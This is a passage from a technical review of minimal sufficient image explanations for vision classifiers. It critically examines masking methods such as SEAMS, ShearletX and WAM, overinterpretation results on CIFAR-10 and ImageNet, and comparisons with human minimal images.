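SEAMS fills removed areas with a mixture of two versions of the picture, one heavily blurred and one strongly distorted by rotations, colour changes and similar effects. The distorted version should stop the network from relying on colours and textures that survive the blur, but its share of the mixture equals the budget α, so it fades as the mask shrinks. With ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the average budget over ten pictures was 0.015. At that budget, the filling is 98.5% blurred original, and the masked picture is a blurred view of the whole scene with a few sharp pixels.

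Those few pixels preserve the prediction well when blur fills the rest of the picture. For the smaller transformer ViT-S/16, with an average budget of 0.017, the class probability averaged 0.934 across ten pictures. When plain grey replaced the blur, the average fell to 0.682, and the probability for a photograph of a coucal, a kind of bird, fell from 1.000 to 0.261. Trędowicz and colleagues therefore say that the pixels are sufficient only together with the filling.

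Their main comparison keeps the top 10% or 20% of pixels under each method's ranking and estimates the rest from neighbouring pixels. These are the average class probabilities, in per cent, for two transformers:

| Ranking method | ViT-B/16, 10% kept | ViT-B/16, 20% kept | DeiT-III-B/16, 10% kept | DeiT-III-B/16, 20% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 74.2 | 80.2 | 76.3 | 83.2 |
| DAVE, a gradient method for transformers | 56.4 | 70.7 | 58.9 | 75.4 |
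| Integrated gradients | 51.0 | 75.3 | 49.6 | 79.0 |
| Extremal perturbations, a smooth-mask method | 23.7 | 47.7 | 26.2 | 54.6 |

SEAMS leads clearly at 10%, but a control experiment makes this lead harder to interpret. With ViT-S/16 on 100 pictures, SEAMS's top 10% of pixels gave a probability of 58.8%, compared with 51.6% for a random scatter of 10%, 28.3% for integrated gradients and 13.5% for a solid box in the centre. Evenly scattered pixels do well because the filling step can reconstruct much of the picture between them. The test therefore puts compact regions at a disadvantage, which may partly explain the low scores for extremal perturbations.

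SEAMS masks often cover less than 2% of a picture, so the test also includes many pixels that SEAMS did not select. A better minimal set can therefore get a worse score. On the first 100 pictures of the comparison, with 10% of pixels kept, stopping after 50 steps gave a score of 79.6%, while the full 500 steps gave 73.1%. According to Trędowicz and colleagues, longer optimisation makes the mask smaller and leaves more of the remaining pixels without a useful ranking.

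SEAMS returns one mask per run and does not guarantee that it is minimal in any of the three senses. When a photograph shows several objects of the same class, such as a basket of strawberries, the mask tends to cover only one or a few of them. Two runs on the same picture and network, with different random seeds, produced masks that shared about 60% of their combined area. SEAMS also requires a lot of computation. The version used in the comparison needed 6,000 forward and backward passes and 49 seconds per picture.

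### Optimising for a high score

CartoonX and SEAMS try to keep the output where it was. Kolek and colleagues instead designed ShearletX, their method based on shearlets, to make the label's score as high as possible. It maximises

E_v [ f(R(m · h + (1 − m) · v)) ] − λ₁ · Σ |m_i| − λ₂ · Σ |R(m · h)|

where m is the mask. The λ₁ term limits the number of shearlet coefficients, and the λ₂ term limits the total brightness of the rebuilt picture. WaveletX is the same method with wavelets. A shearlet mask for a picture of 256 by 256 pixels has about 3.2 million entries, 49 times as many as a wavelet mask, which is one reason why ShearletX is slower.

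The choice between preserving a score and maximising it affects what the mask can remove. Suppose the full picture scores 0.60, and one mask gives 0.55 while another gives 0.95. Minimising squared distortion selects the first mask because its score is closer to the original. Maximising the score selects the second, which may score higher because it removes everything that lowered the label's score. In that case, the masked image shows the evidence for the label but not the parts of the picture that made the classifier less confident.

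The same concern applies to the optimised minimal images that Kasmi and colleagues made with WAM. The objective printed in their paper minimises the class score, so an optimiser that followed it would search for masks that destroy the prediction. This does not fit their result that the score held or rose with up to 90% of the coefficients set to zero. The most likely explanation is a missing minus sign, in which case the real procedure would search for a high score with few coefficients.

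If so, the 90% figure shows that a suitable 10% of the coefficients can produce a strong prediction, but not that the classifier gave them the same weight in the full picture, where other coefficients may have counteracted them. Reporting the original score beside the new one would help readers spot exaggeration, as would comparing the optimised image with one that matches the original score.

The difference may matter less in practice than in theory. Kolek and colleagues tried four distortion measures in CartoonX, including one that pushes the label's probability toward 1, and saw no significant effect on the images. But they compared the images by eye, so they could have missed small changes that raised the score.

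Kolek and colleagues tested ShearletX on 50 ImageNet pictures by restoring first the coefficients its mask had selected and then the rest. The score initially rose faster than with any competing method, but collapsed after peaking. They attribute the collapse to the arbitrary order in which the unselected coefficients were restored. Even so, the selected coefficients supported a high score only while many of the others were missing.

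### Edges that the mask draws

An optimiser can also raise the score by using the mask to draw shapes, as it did with the artificial barn. That image's label came from the shape of the mask, so the image is weak evidence of why the classifier recognised the original barn.

Kolek and colleagues credit this objection to a 2017 paper by Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi, who responded by forcing masks to be smooth. ShearletX leaves the mask free to vary but applies it to shearlet coefficients, which limits the edges it can create. In an idealised picture with unlimited resolution, these coefficients shrink rapidly at finer scales where the picture is smooth and more slowly at an edge. The mask multiplies each coefficient by a number between 0 and 1, so the coefficients in a smooth area still shrink rapidly and the mask cannot create an edge there.

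Real pictures have a finest scale, so this proof does not settle the matter for them. Kolek and colleagues therefore count the false edges with a hallucination score:

HS = (edge pixels in the minimal image that are not edge pixels in the original) / (edge pixels in the original)

If the original has 1,000 edge pixels and the minimal image has 300, of which 50 are new, the score is 50/1,000 = 0.05. Kolek and colleagues used this score to show that unconstrained pixel masks create far more false edges than wavelet masks. In the same experiment, smooth pixel masks scored close to zero, and ShearletX and WaveletX scored somewhat higher on average. The researchers say that very few artificial edges are visible at a score of around 0.01.

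The experiment also shows why efficiency alone is a poor test of a mask. Kolek and colleagues measured efficiency by dividing the share of the class probability that each mask retained by the share of the picture's information it retained. When they measured information by entropy, the unconstrained pixel masks scored best. Those masks seemed to explain the prediction with very little of the picture, but they had added edges that the original did not contain. The researchers rejected them because of their hallucination scores.

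A masked image with a low hallucination score can still show an object that was never there, because removing real edges can also create one, and the score does not count removed edges. Two CartoonX images may be examples. In the first, a man holding a dog seems to be holding a baby, and the network had labelled the original photograph "diaper". The second comes from a photograph of a dog on a leopard-patterned chair, which the network labelled "Egyptian cat". CartoonX joined the dog's head to parts of the chair, which became the cat's body and legs.

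Kolek and colleagues suggest that these images show what the network detected in the photographs. This is plausible because the network gave the wrong labels to the full pictures, before any masking. But the optimiser had to preserve the label "diaper" or "Egyptian cat", and it could have assembled the baby or the cat from edges that the network had combined differently. One test would be to alter the supposed evidence in the full photograph, for instance by replacing the leopard pattern with plain fabric, and see whether the label changes.

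## What minimal images show about object detail and background

Kasmi and colleagues conclude from their wavelet minimal images that a classifier may need fine detail in one part of an object but not in others, and that it can give the same label without the background. Some of their evidence is averaged over 1,000 pictures, but much of it comes from a handful of examples.

### The cat and the fox

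In the WCAM paper by Kasmi and colleagues, the cat's minimal image has fine detail around the eyes, but the fox regains its label without such detail. Both pictures keep their labels with the background completely hidden.

These are a few chosen examples. The paper doesn't report how often minimal images across a dataset keep detail around the eyes or leave out the background. Even if Kasmi and colleagues had picked the two pictures at random, two successes would be weak evidence about other pictures. If only 22% of pictures kept their labels without the background, two random pictures would still both keep theirs about 5% of the time. If 100 random pictures all kept their labels, the same reasoning would put the rate at 97% or more.

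The examples also may not reflect a difference between cats and foxes. In another experiment in the same paper, Kasmi and colleagues added up each picture's Sobol indices by scale and orientation to get a short list of numbers describing which scales affected the network's output. They measured the distances between these lists for 50 pictures from each of 20 ImageNet classes. Lists for pictures of the same class were about as far apart as lists for pictures drawn at random from all of ImageNet, and the distances were too large to be explained by noise from the random masks. Another photograph of a cat might therefore regain its label without any detail around the eyes.

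Fine detail may still affect the network, even though the fox label can return without it. In WCAM's map of a fox, the fur in the ear was among the important areas.

### An elephant at three scales

Kasmi and colleagues later applied WAM, which separates importance by scale, to a photograph of an elephant. The trunk and ears were important at every scale, from fine texture through intermediate contours to coarse edges. Kasmi and colleagues conclude that the model recognises the elephant by its trunk and ears but needs all three kinds of structure.

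As with the two tyres of the bus, the map does not show whether the label requires all three scales over the trunk and ears or whether any one would be enough. A researcher could find out by running the classifier on all eight combinations of keeping or removing each scale there.

Kasmi and colleagues also show a rebuilt picture of the elephant, which they say needs high-resolution detail in the centre and no details in the background. This claim about the background is weaker than the one they make for the cat and the fox, because a background without details can still contain a blurred savannah, whose colours and horizon might help the classifier.

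### What disappears first

In a separate experiment, Kasmi and colleagues optimised a mask over the wavelet coefficients, presumably to keep the class score high while a penalty α pushed the mask entries towards zero. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, ran 500 optimisation steps and varied α from 0 to 100 for each picture, with higher values removing more coefficients.

As α rises, the background disappears first, then the colours, and eventually the shape of the labelled object. The search starts from the full picture, so this order compares the end results for different values of α and doesn't trace the steps of a single run. Kasmi and colleagues illustrate the order with example images and do not report how many of the 1,000 pictures follow it. Their averages concern other results:

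| Result from the WAM paper | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Many coefficients can go before the class score falls | Average over 1,000 pictures |
| A standard ResNet relies more on fine scales than adversarially trained ones | Average over 1,000 explanations |
| The elephant's trunk and ears matter at three scales | One picture |
| Background disappears first, then colour, then shape | Example images |
| Minimal images keep texture and edges but lose colour | Example images |

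The first average is partly due to a few coefficients holding most of the information in a photograph. To see how much the classifier contributes, a researcher could keep only the largest coefficients, chosen without using the classifier, and compare the two curves.

Contrast could also affect the order of disappearance. When mask entry m_i changes slightly, the score changes at a rate of

h_i · ∂f/∂h_i

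where h_i is the coefficient and f the class score. The penalty on each entry is the same, so the optimiser tends to drop entries for which this product is small. Suppose the classifier is equally sensitive to two coefficients, one with a value of 10 in the animal's outline and one with a value of 1 in some faint grass. The product is ten times larger for the outline, so the grass disappears at a lower α. A faint background can therefore go first even if the classifier responds to it as strongly, per unit of contrast, as to the object.

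The loss of colour is harder to attribute to low contrast, because smooth areas of colour depend mainly on approximation coefficients, which are usually large. These coefficients also carry average brightness, so a mask that removes them removes both. If that happened here, the examples show that edges and texture can support a high score without the original colour and brightness, but they do not show the effect of removing colour alone.

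### Texture or shape

Kasmi and colleagues say these minimal images show that an ordinary ResNet relies on texture. They say this is the same bias that a 2019 study by Robert Geirhos and colleagues found in standard networks trained on ImageNet.

The order of disappearance does not clearly support this interpretation, because it shows when the object's shape disappears but not when its texture does. If fur or scales remain after the outline has vanished, the network can probably produce a high score from texture alone, but if texture and outline vanish together, the images are not evidence for either one. Fine wavelet coefficients describe both texture and sharp edges, and Kasmi and colleagues themselves write that both kinds of information are essential in their further examples.

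Kasmi and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment on a network trained to rely on shape, but leave this to future work. If that network's minimal images contained just as much texture, the texture would more likely come from the optimiser or the wavelet components than from a bias in the ordinary ResNet.

A more direct test is to remove the texture and keep the outline. *Fragment-Aware Vision Transformers for Fresco-Fragment Style Classification* (2026) runs this test on networks that sort pieces of broken frescoes by style. Predictions worsened most when the researchers changed the inside of a fragment, for example by blurring it strongly, shuffling its pixels or replacing it with its average colour. Keeping only the silhouette caused a large drop in performance, so the fragment's shape was not sufficient. This is unsurprising, since the way a wall breaks has little to do with how someone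 painted it. An elephant's outline carries far more information about its class, so the same test on ImageNet pictures could have a different result.

### Which objects a scene classifier keeps

The scene experiment by Zhou and colleagues, first published in 2014, counted what remained in its minimal images. Their network, Places-CNN, had learned from 2.4 million examples to sort photographs into 205 kinds of scene, and it classified 50% of test pictures correctly. Each label names a place, such as a bedroom, so the count shows which of the things in that place remain in the minimal images.

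They automatically divided each picture into segments, then repeatedly removed the segment whose removal lowered the correct scene's score the least, until the network misclassified the picture. To remove segments, they edited the differences between neighbouring pixels, a computer graphics technique that should leave fewer hard borders than painting the segments black.

The bedrooms that survived this process usually contained the bed. To check this, Zhou and colleagues repeated the removals on the SUN database, where people had already outlined and named the objects. These are the shares of cases in which the minimal image retained each object:

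| Scene | Objects retained |
|---|---|
| Bedroom | Bed 87%, wall 28%, window 21% |
| Art gallery | Paintings 81%, pictures 58% |
| Amusement park | Carousel 75%, ride 64%, roller coaster 50% |
| Bookstore | Bookcase 96%, books 68%, shelves 67% |

The paper does not report how many pictures each percentage is based on. SUN had 8,220 fully annotated pictures in the 205 categories, or about 40 per category on average, and the network would have misclassified some of them. With 40 pictures, a result of 87% would have a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points.

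Zhou and colleagues also don't report how often an object would survive if they removed segments at random. If the average minimal bedroom image kept a quarter of its segments, each object would survive about 25% of the time by chance, which is close to the rates for the wall and window. The bed survived three to four times as often as either, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference. Size probably doesn't either, because walls are usually larger than beds.

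The percentages probably understate the role of objects that can replace each other. If either books or shelves are enough for "bookstore", the procedure removes one kind and keeps the other, so each gets a lower percentage than it would without a substitute. Counting objects over many minimal sets from each picture would help get around this problem, because it would show whether a bed appears in every set for a bedroom or only in some. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) uses beam search to collect as many of these sets as it can find in each picture. The sets are made of SLIC segments, and each must keep at least 90% of the original score for the correct class when everything else is blurred.

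Zhou and colleagues found object detectors among the 256 units in the network's last convolutional layer, but 115 of the units did not detect objects. They therefore say that the network could also use other representations, such as texture.

### Measuring overlap with the object

The claim that a classifier needs an object's detail but not its background can be turned into a number. For each picture, a researcher needs the minimal image and an outline of the labelled object. At each scale j, the share of kept components inside the outline is

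I_j = (1/n_j) · Σ p_i

where n_j is the number of components kept at that scale, the sum runs over those components, and p_i is the fraction of component i's area that lies inside the outline.

This fraction matters because many components straddle the object's outline, especially at coarse scales. For example, WCAM's cells with the Haar wavelet are 16 pixels wide for the finest details and 32 for the rest. A square object 112 pixels wide fills a quarter of a 224 by 224 picture. If its top-left corner is 8 pixels from the top and left edges, the object touches 64 cells in each grid of the finest details, and 28 of them straddle its outline. In each coarser grid, it touches 16 cells, and 12 straddle the outline. Smoother wavelets have longer patterns, so even more of their coefficients mix object and background.

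Now suppose that the minimal image of this object keeps 40 cells. All the counts in this table are invented:

| Scale | Cells kept | Wholly inside | Straddling | Outside | Share inside | Expected for random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finest details | 24 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 83% | 25% |
| Coarser details | 10 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 50% | 25% |
| Approximation | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 25% | 25% |

In the first row, the cells that straddle the object's edge are half inside it, so that row's share is (18 + 4 × 0.5) / 24, or 83%. In the other two rows, the straddling cells are three quarters inside.

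Over all 40 cells, the share inside the object is 66%, but it varies by scale. The finest details come mostly from the object, while the six approximation cells lie inside it no more often than random cells would. Four of those six show a blurred piece of the background. This classifier may not need fine detail from the background, but the minimal image is no evidence that it needs only the object.

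The overall share also depends on how cells that straddle the outline are counted. It drops to 50% if only cells wholly inside the outline count, and rises to 75% if every cell that touches the object counts. *Fragment-Aware Vision Transformers for Fresco-Fragment Style Classification* avoids this choice by reporting separate shares of importance for the interior, boundary and background.

The random sets used for comparison should have as many components at each scale as the minimal image. Three quarters of WCAM's cells hold the finest details, so sets drawn from the whole mask would contain too few coarse cells. Drawing many sets also shows how much the share varies by chance. In the invented example, the standard deviation is about 8 percentage points for 24 cells of the finest details, 11 for ten coarser cells and 14 for six approximation cells. The 83% is therefore far above chance,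 but the 50% is only about two standard deviations above it and would need support from more pictures.

Random sets are still a weak baseline, because photographers often focus on the subject and blur the background, so the largest detail coefficients lie inside the object whatever the classifier does. A stricter comparison would select the largest coefficients at each scale without running the classifier. If that selection also had 83% of its finest cells inside the object, the minimal image's 83% would reflect how photographs are taken more than how the classifier works. Objects also tend to be near the centre, so it would help to repeat the measurement with outlines from other pictures.

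### Measurements on many pictures

The validation set of ImageNet-S already provides object outlines for such a test, covering 12,419 pictures in 919 ImageNet categories. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) compares these outlines with masks from an automatic tool, GroundedSAM, and reports an average intersection over union of 0.93. This is the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover, so 1 would be a perfect match. However, the researchers asked the tool to mask any other foreground objects as well as the named class, so if a picture had a bucket beside the labelled object, a minimal set on the bucket would count as foreground.

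*Concept Regions Matter* also uses intersection over union to decide whether errors by CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, stem from the foreground or the background. This measure works less well for minimal images because they can be much smaller than the object. If a minimal image covers 4% of the picture and lies entirely inside an object that covers 25%, its intersection over union with the object is only 0.16.

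*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) instead measures the share of positive importance that falls inside the ImageNet-S outline. It does so on 879 pictures for a ResNet-50 and 914 for a vision transformer, and leaves out objects that cover 2% of the picture or less. A large object can get a high share simply because it fills most of the picture. *ForAug* (2025) corrects for this by dividing the object's share of the importance by its share of the area:

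foreground focus = (importance of object / importance of picture) / (area of object / area of picture)

If every pixel has equal importance, the result is 1. An object that covers a quarter of the picture and has half the importance gets 2. *ForAug* reports that its training method, which recombines objects and backgrounds, raised this number for ViT, DeiT and ResNet under three heatmap methods. The number also depends on the heatmap method. With Grad-CAM, the transformer Swin scored below 1, which the researchers suspect is due to how Grad-CAM works on that network.

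Kasmi and colleagues tested WAM's location accuracy on 1,456 pictures from PASCAL VOC 2012, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object. They used a test called the pointing game, which counts a success when the most important point in the map lies on the labelled object. Across four networks, WAM's success rate was 54% to 63%, compared with 44% to 53% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM and its successor Grad-CAM++ have identical scores on all four networks but different insertion scores in the same paper, so one set of figures may be a mistake. Kasmi and colleagues do not report how often a point in the centre of the picture would succeed. The test also does not assess the rest of the map or how importance divides between scales.

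All these figures describe heatmaps, but a small sufficient set can lie outside the region that holds most of a heatmap's importance. Kelly and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ReX's minimal pixel sets are "almost always inside, or overlapping" the outlines that people draw. This criterion is lenient, because a single shared pixel counts as overlap, so two thousand pixels scattered at random would almost always meet it. Comparing the share of each set's pixels inside the outline with the share for random sets of the same size would be more informative.

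Even a high share would not show what the classifier relies on. *Where Not to Learn* (2026), which trains classifiers to base their predictions on the annotated object, warns that "attribution agreement alone still does not prove causal reliance". A researcher can get stronger evidence by changing the object and the background separately and recording how each change affects the label.

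## Minimal images across models, and those people cannot recognise

A minimal image that keeps the bed for "bedroom" is easy to accept, because a person might have kept it too. But networks can also keep their prediction when people cannot recognise anything in what is left of the picture. Carter and colleagues (NeurIPS 2021) call this overinterpretation, which they define as finding strong evidence for a class in regions that contain nothing meaningful to a person.

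### Confident predictions from a few dozen pixels

Carter and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on the 32 by 32 photographs of CIFAR-10. They used backward selection to look for small sets of pixels that kept the predicted class at a confidence of at least 99% when all other pixels were set to the mean colour. They could do this only for test pictures that already reached 99%, between 7,829 and 9,048 of the 10,000, depending on the network. The average set contained 2.2% to 2.5% of the pixels, or 22 to 26 out of 1,024.

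They also fixed the size at 5% of each picture, about 51 pixels, and measured accuracy in per cent. The last two columns of this table are for new networks trained only on these reduced pictures.

| Network | Full pictures | Selected 5% | Random 5% | Retrained on selected 5% | Retrained on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
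| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

The original networks lost almost no accuracy on the selected pixels and were slightly more confident than on the full pictures. This is likely because backward selection keeps whichever pixels best preserve the predicted class, so a picture that the network labels correctly will usually stay correct. The second and third columns show that a sufficient set of 51 pixels exists for nearly every picture, but they are not independent evidence that those pixels contain much information about the class.

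One ResNet18 classified the pixel subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18 with a different random start reached only 25.8%, a ResNet20 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%. Chance is 10%, so the subsets contain some information that other networks can use, but not much. Carter and colleagues infer that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns that a network could learn to rely on. Another possible explanation is that the search, which runs the network about half a million times per picture, finds pixels that work only because of quirks in how that one network responds to nearly blank input.

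### The test with four people

Carter and colleagues asked four participants to sort reduced versions of 100 test pictures into the ten classes. The networks had classified all 100 correctly with at least 99% confidence. The participants first saw every picture with 5% of its pixels, then with 30%, then with 50%. Their average accuracy was 19.2% at the 5% level, 40.0% at 30% and 68.2% at 50%, compared with about 94% for people who see full CIFAR-10 pictures. Carter and colleagues suggest that people beat chance at 5% because of colour, since blue pixels make an aeroplane, a ship or a bird more likely.

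The sample of four people is small, and they had no training pictures to practise on. A bigger problem is that networks that had no part in selecting the pixels also did badly. The participants' 19.2% is far below the 94.8% of the network for which the pixels were selected, but not far below the 26% to 29% of these other networks. This comparison is rough, because the participants saw only 100 pictures and their subsets came from earlier versions of the networks. The 5% subsets seem almost unrecognisable to people and to every network except the one they came from. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people cannot recognise these minimal images, but weaker evidence of a general difference between people and networks.

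### What the retrained networks learned

Carter and colleagues tested whether the networks were confident on a few pixels only because they were overconfident in general. They rescaled the confidences to match the networks' actual accuracy. The average set grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the picture for ResNet18 and from 2.4% to 2.9% for ResNet20. These sets are still far too small for people to recognise. For VGG16, the average set grew to 8.3%, but only 23 pictures still reached 99% confidence.

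Carter and colleagues answered the objection mainly by retraining. They trained a network on only the selected 5% of each picture's pixels, and it classified new pictures reduced in the same way almost as accurately as an ordinary network classifies full ones. They conclude that the selected pixels contain real statistical patterns that carry over from the training pictures to the test pictures.

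Their own tests across architectures suggest a different reading. A ResNet18 trained on pixels selected by a ResNet20 reached 92.5%, the same as the ResNet20 and below the 95.2% that a ResNet18 normally gets. A ResNet20 trained on the ResNet18's pixels reached 94.9%, more than a ResNet20 normally gets on full pictures. The new networks may have learned to recover the old network's prediction, which the pattern of kept pixels could reveal regardless of their colours. The retrained ResNets also got only about 21% on full pictures. Carter and colleagues caution that a network trained on subsets may not rely on the same features as the original.

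On ImageNet, where they kept 10% of the pixels, the random control did surprisingly well:

| Network | Full pictures | Retrained on selected 10% | Retrained on random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 77.2 | 71.4 | 64.5 |
| ResNet50 | 76.1 | 65.7 | 55.7 |

Networks retrained on random pixels thus reached most of the accuracy of those retrained on selected ones. For Inception v3, random pixels gave slightly better top-five accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-ranked classes (85.4% against 83.7%). Inception v3 takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, so a random tenth is almost 9,000 pixels spread over the whole scene, from which a network can learn to recognise a good deal. The success of retraining on ImageNet is therefore only weak evidence that the selected pixels are especially informative. On CIFAR-10, random pixels gave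 only about 50% accuracy, so selecting pixels clearly helped.

### Sets along the border

Carter and colleagues also searched for sufficient sets in ImageNet pictures, using a pretrained Inception v3 and a threshold of 90%. The sets averaged 9.1% of the picture overall, but 1.1% for "bearskin" and 40.0% for "English foxhound". In a photograph of a pizza, the set was mostly the edge of the plate and the table. For a giant panda it included bamboo, and for a traffic light it was in the sky. Across 1,000 randomly chosen pictures, the kept pixels were concentrated along the borders, although the labelled object is usually near the centre. Carter and colleagues conclude that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

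The search method may have favoured border pixels. On ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used the faster gradient version of backward selection. When they ran it on CIFAR-10, it also selected mostly border pixels, and its maps differed from those of the exact search. Even in the exact search, ResNet20's cluster of pixels along the bottom border moved towards the centre when they broke ties at random.

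Carter and colleagues reply that every set is valid, because each one passed the threshold when they ran the network on it. They are right that border pixels are enough for the prediction, but this doesn't show that the network depends on them more than on the centre. If a picture has sufficient sets in both places, which one the researcher sees depends on the search method. ReX, for example, finds sets that nearly always overlap the object.

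Two remedies in the paper produced larger sufficient sets. Averaging the outputs of several networks also raised accuracy. Hiding a random fifth of the pixels during both training and testing raised ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted pictures from 75.1% to 80.4%, but lowered it by a point on clean pictures. Training a network to resist adversarial changes did not solve the problem, and a vision transformer also kept its label on an apparently meaningless set, but the paper supports these two findings only with examples.

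### The smallest pictures that people recognise

Five years earlier, Ullman and colleagues had looked for the minimal images that people could recognise. They started with recognisable pictures of objects and reduced them step by step, by cropping them or lowering their resolution. A version counted as minimal if people recognised it but did not recognise any of its five further reductions. Over 15,000 people took part, according to slides from CBMM, an MIT research centre that studies brains and machines.

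The last step usually made the object much harder to recognise. In four pairs of pictures on the slides, a small further reduction cut the share of people who recognised the object from 93% to 3%, from 79% to 0%, from 88% to 14% and from 88% to 16%. The difference between the two rates, called the recognition gap, averaged 0.71 for people.

People can still make sense of these images, unlike the CIFAR-10 subsets. In *Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images*, Ben-Yosef, Assif and Ullman (2017) report that people consistently identified an average of eight elements within a single minimal image, such as an ear or the knot of a tie. When the researchers removed particular relations between those elements, in some cases by recolouring four pixels or fewer to match their neighbours, recognition often fell significantly. People still need hundreds to thousands of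 milliseconds to recognise a minimal image, much longer than for a full picture of an object, according to *What takes the brain so long* (2020).

Ullman's results differ from Carter and colleagues' partly because the two searches can keep different parts of an image. Ullman's participants saw intact rectangular crops, in which features such as an eye keep their shape. Carter and colleagues' backward selection can keep any pixels, and 51 scattered pixels rarely preserve a shape. A network limited to rectangular crops might well have minimal images that people find easier to recognise.

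*A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (2022) searches for the smallest patches that a network still classifies correctly. Each correctly classified patch is cropped into four smaller ones, each with 75% of its height and width and therefore 56% of its area. The program enlarges each patch to the network's normal input size and continues until the label is wrong. No part of the input is blank, so there is no need to choose a baseline, but enlarging a patch changes the scale of everything in it. The paper also concludes, from a separate experiment, that the features needed to recognise objects in Sketchy, a dataset of drawings, span at most 4% to 5% of the picture.

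### Do networks have the same breaking point?

Ullman and colleagues tested several computer models on the human minimal images and their unrecognisable reductions. According to the Weizmann Institute, where part of the team worked, these were a model of the primate visual system, three older computer-vision methods and a deep convolutional network. The recognition gap averaged 0.14 for the models, with a spread of 0.24, and 0.71 for people, with a spread of 0.05. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models lack.

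Funke and colleagues question the comparison because the pictures were selected by testing people. Each picture was at the point where human recognition collapses, and there was no reason for a model's recognition to collapse at the same point. They cite a 2019 study by Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix that instead used a network to select fragile pictures. On those, the network had a moderately large gap and people had a small one. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, also found sharp falls when they defined minimal images for algorithms. Funke and colleagues report that in their own experiment, the difference between people and machines did not hold once they made the conditions more equal.

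A sharp fall in recognition is less informative about a network than about people, however. A network gives each crop one fixed label, so a search that stops at the first wrong label always ends with a step from right to wrong. Researchers measure human recognition as the percentage of viewers who recognise a crop, and that could have fallen only slightly at the last step, for example from 55% to 45%. The average fall of 71 points is therefore a finding about human vision. For a comparable finding about a network, researchers would have to measure how far its confidence falls.

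The original claim still holds in a narrower form. The networks of the time did not depend on the same details as people, because cuts that made a picture unrecognisable to people made little difference to the networks. Even so, networks seem to have breaking points of their own.

### Fifteen networks on the same pictures

If minimal images depend so much on the viewer, they should also differ between networks. Kelly and colleagues tested this in 2025 with much newer models than Carter's. They ran ReX on 15 networks, three from each of five architectures, using 1,000 random ImageNet pictures, half from the validation set and half from the test set. The settings and random seed were the same throughout. A set of pixels counted as sufficient if the network gave it the original label, at any confidence. The figures below cover only the validation pictures, whose true labels are known. For each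 architecture, they give the lowest and highest average among its three networks.

| Architecture | Share of picture, correct label | Share of picture, wrong label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNext-V2 | 4.8–7.5% | 6.1–12.2% | 88.0–89.4% |
| EVA | 5.2–6.8% | 6.5–9.0% | 89.0–89.4% |
| ViT | 9.8–15.4% | 11.1–17.0% | 87.2–90.0% |
| ResNet152 | 13.0–13.7% | 15.5–18.7% | 82.8–84.2% |
| Inception | 22.4–24.6% | 26.1–27.1% | 80.0–84.0% |

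The division between small and large sets does not match the division between transformers (ViT and EVA) and convolutional networks (the other three). Kelly and colleagues compared the architectures with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which uses ranks and does not assume a normal distribution. The differences were statistically significant (H = 1,176, p < 0.001). Within each architecture, they compared the networks with a Friedman test, which accounts for all networks seeing the same pictures. These differences were significant for every architecture except Inception.

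They measured overlap for the best network of each architecture, on pictures that all five got right. The measure was the Dice coefficient, which for two sets of pixels A and B is

2 · |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The coefficient is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no pixel in common. Its average ranged from 0.14 for EVA and Inception to 0.30 for ConvNext and ViT. Low values are partly due to differences in set size. If EVA's set covers 5.2% of the picture and Inception's covers 22.4%, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.38, even when the smaller set lies entirely inside the larger. Two random sets of those sizes would score about 0.08. For ConvNext and ViT, the maximum is about 0.78, and random sets would again score about 0.08. Both pairs therefore overlap more than random sets would, but much less than their sizes allow.

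The position of the kept pixels also varied between models. One measure of this is the Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any pixel in one model's set lies from the nearest pixel in the other's. The average distance ranged from 79 between ViT and ResNet152 to 139 between ConvNext and Inception. In one photograph of a seashell, four networks kept pixels near the top of the shell, while a ResNet152 kept a few in a completely different place.

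These differences agree with the poor transfer that Carter and colleagues found, but they are less direct evidence. Kelly and colleagues took only the highest-ranked set from each picture, and a picture can contain others, so the ResNet152 might also have recognised the seashell from the top of the shell. Carter and colleagues tested this kind of possibility by giving one network's pixels to another, but Kelly and colleagues report no such test. They also don't report how much ReX's sets change when it is run on the same network with a different random seed, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the search.

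### What a small set says about a network

Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting and call the large models "myopic". They also offer a more favourable explanation. A picture that is 95% blank is unlike anything in ordinary training data, so a network that still labels it correctly handles unusual input well.

The networks with the smallest sets, EVA and ConvNext-V2, point towards the second explanation. Both were first trained to predict the content of hidden patches in pictures with large parts missing, and the Inception networks were not. The size of a minimal set could therefore depend as much on whether the network was trained on masked pictures as on how much of a normal picture it uses.

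Networks with smaller sets also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about −0.8 between average set size and accuracy across the 15 networks in the study. This is evidence against the idea that small sets indicate a bad model. Carter and colleagues take larger sets as a sign of less overinterpretation, because people recognise larger subsets more easily. But they decline to compare networks by set size, because confidence does not mean the same thing in each network.

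### Several separate sets in one picture

A prediction that rests on one small set would be fragile, whereas a prediction with many small sets behind it has plenty of support. Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024), in *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, therefore count the sets instead of measuring one. They call the result Minimal Sufficient Views. Their search uses the average training picture as the baseline and works as follows:

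1. Divide the region under study, at first the whole picture, into 16 segments.
2. Hide each segment in turn and find the one whose absence changes the score of the predicted class the least.
3. If the label survives without that segment, drop it, divide what is left into 16 new segments and go back to step 2.
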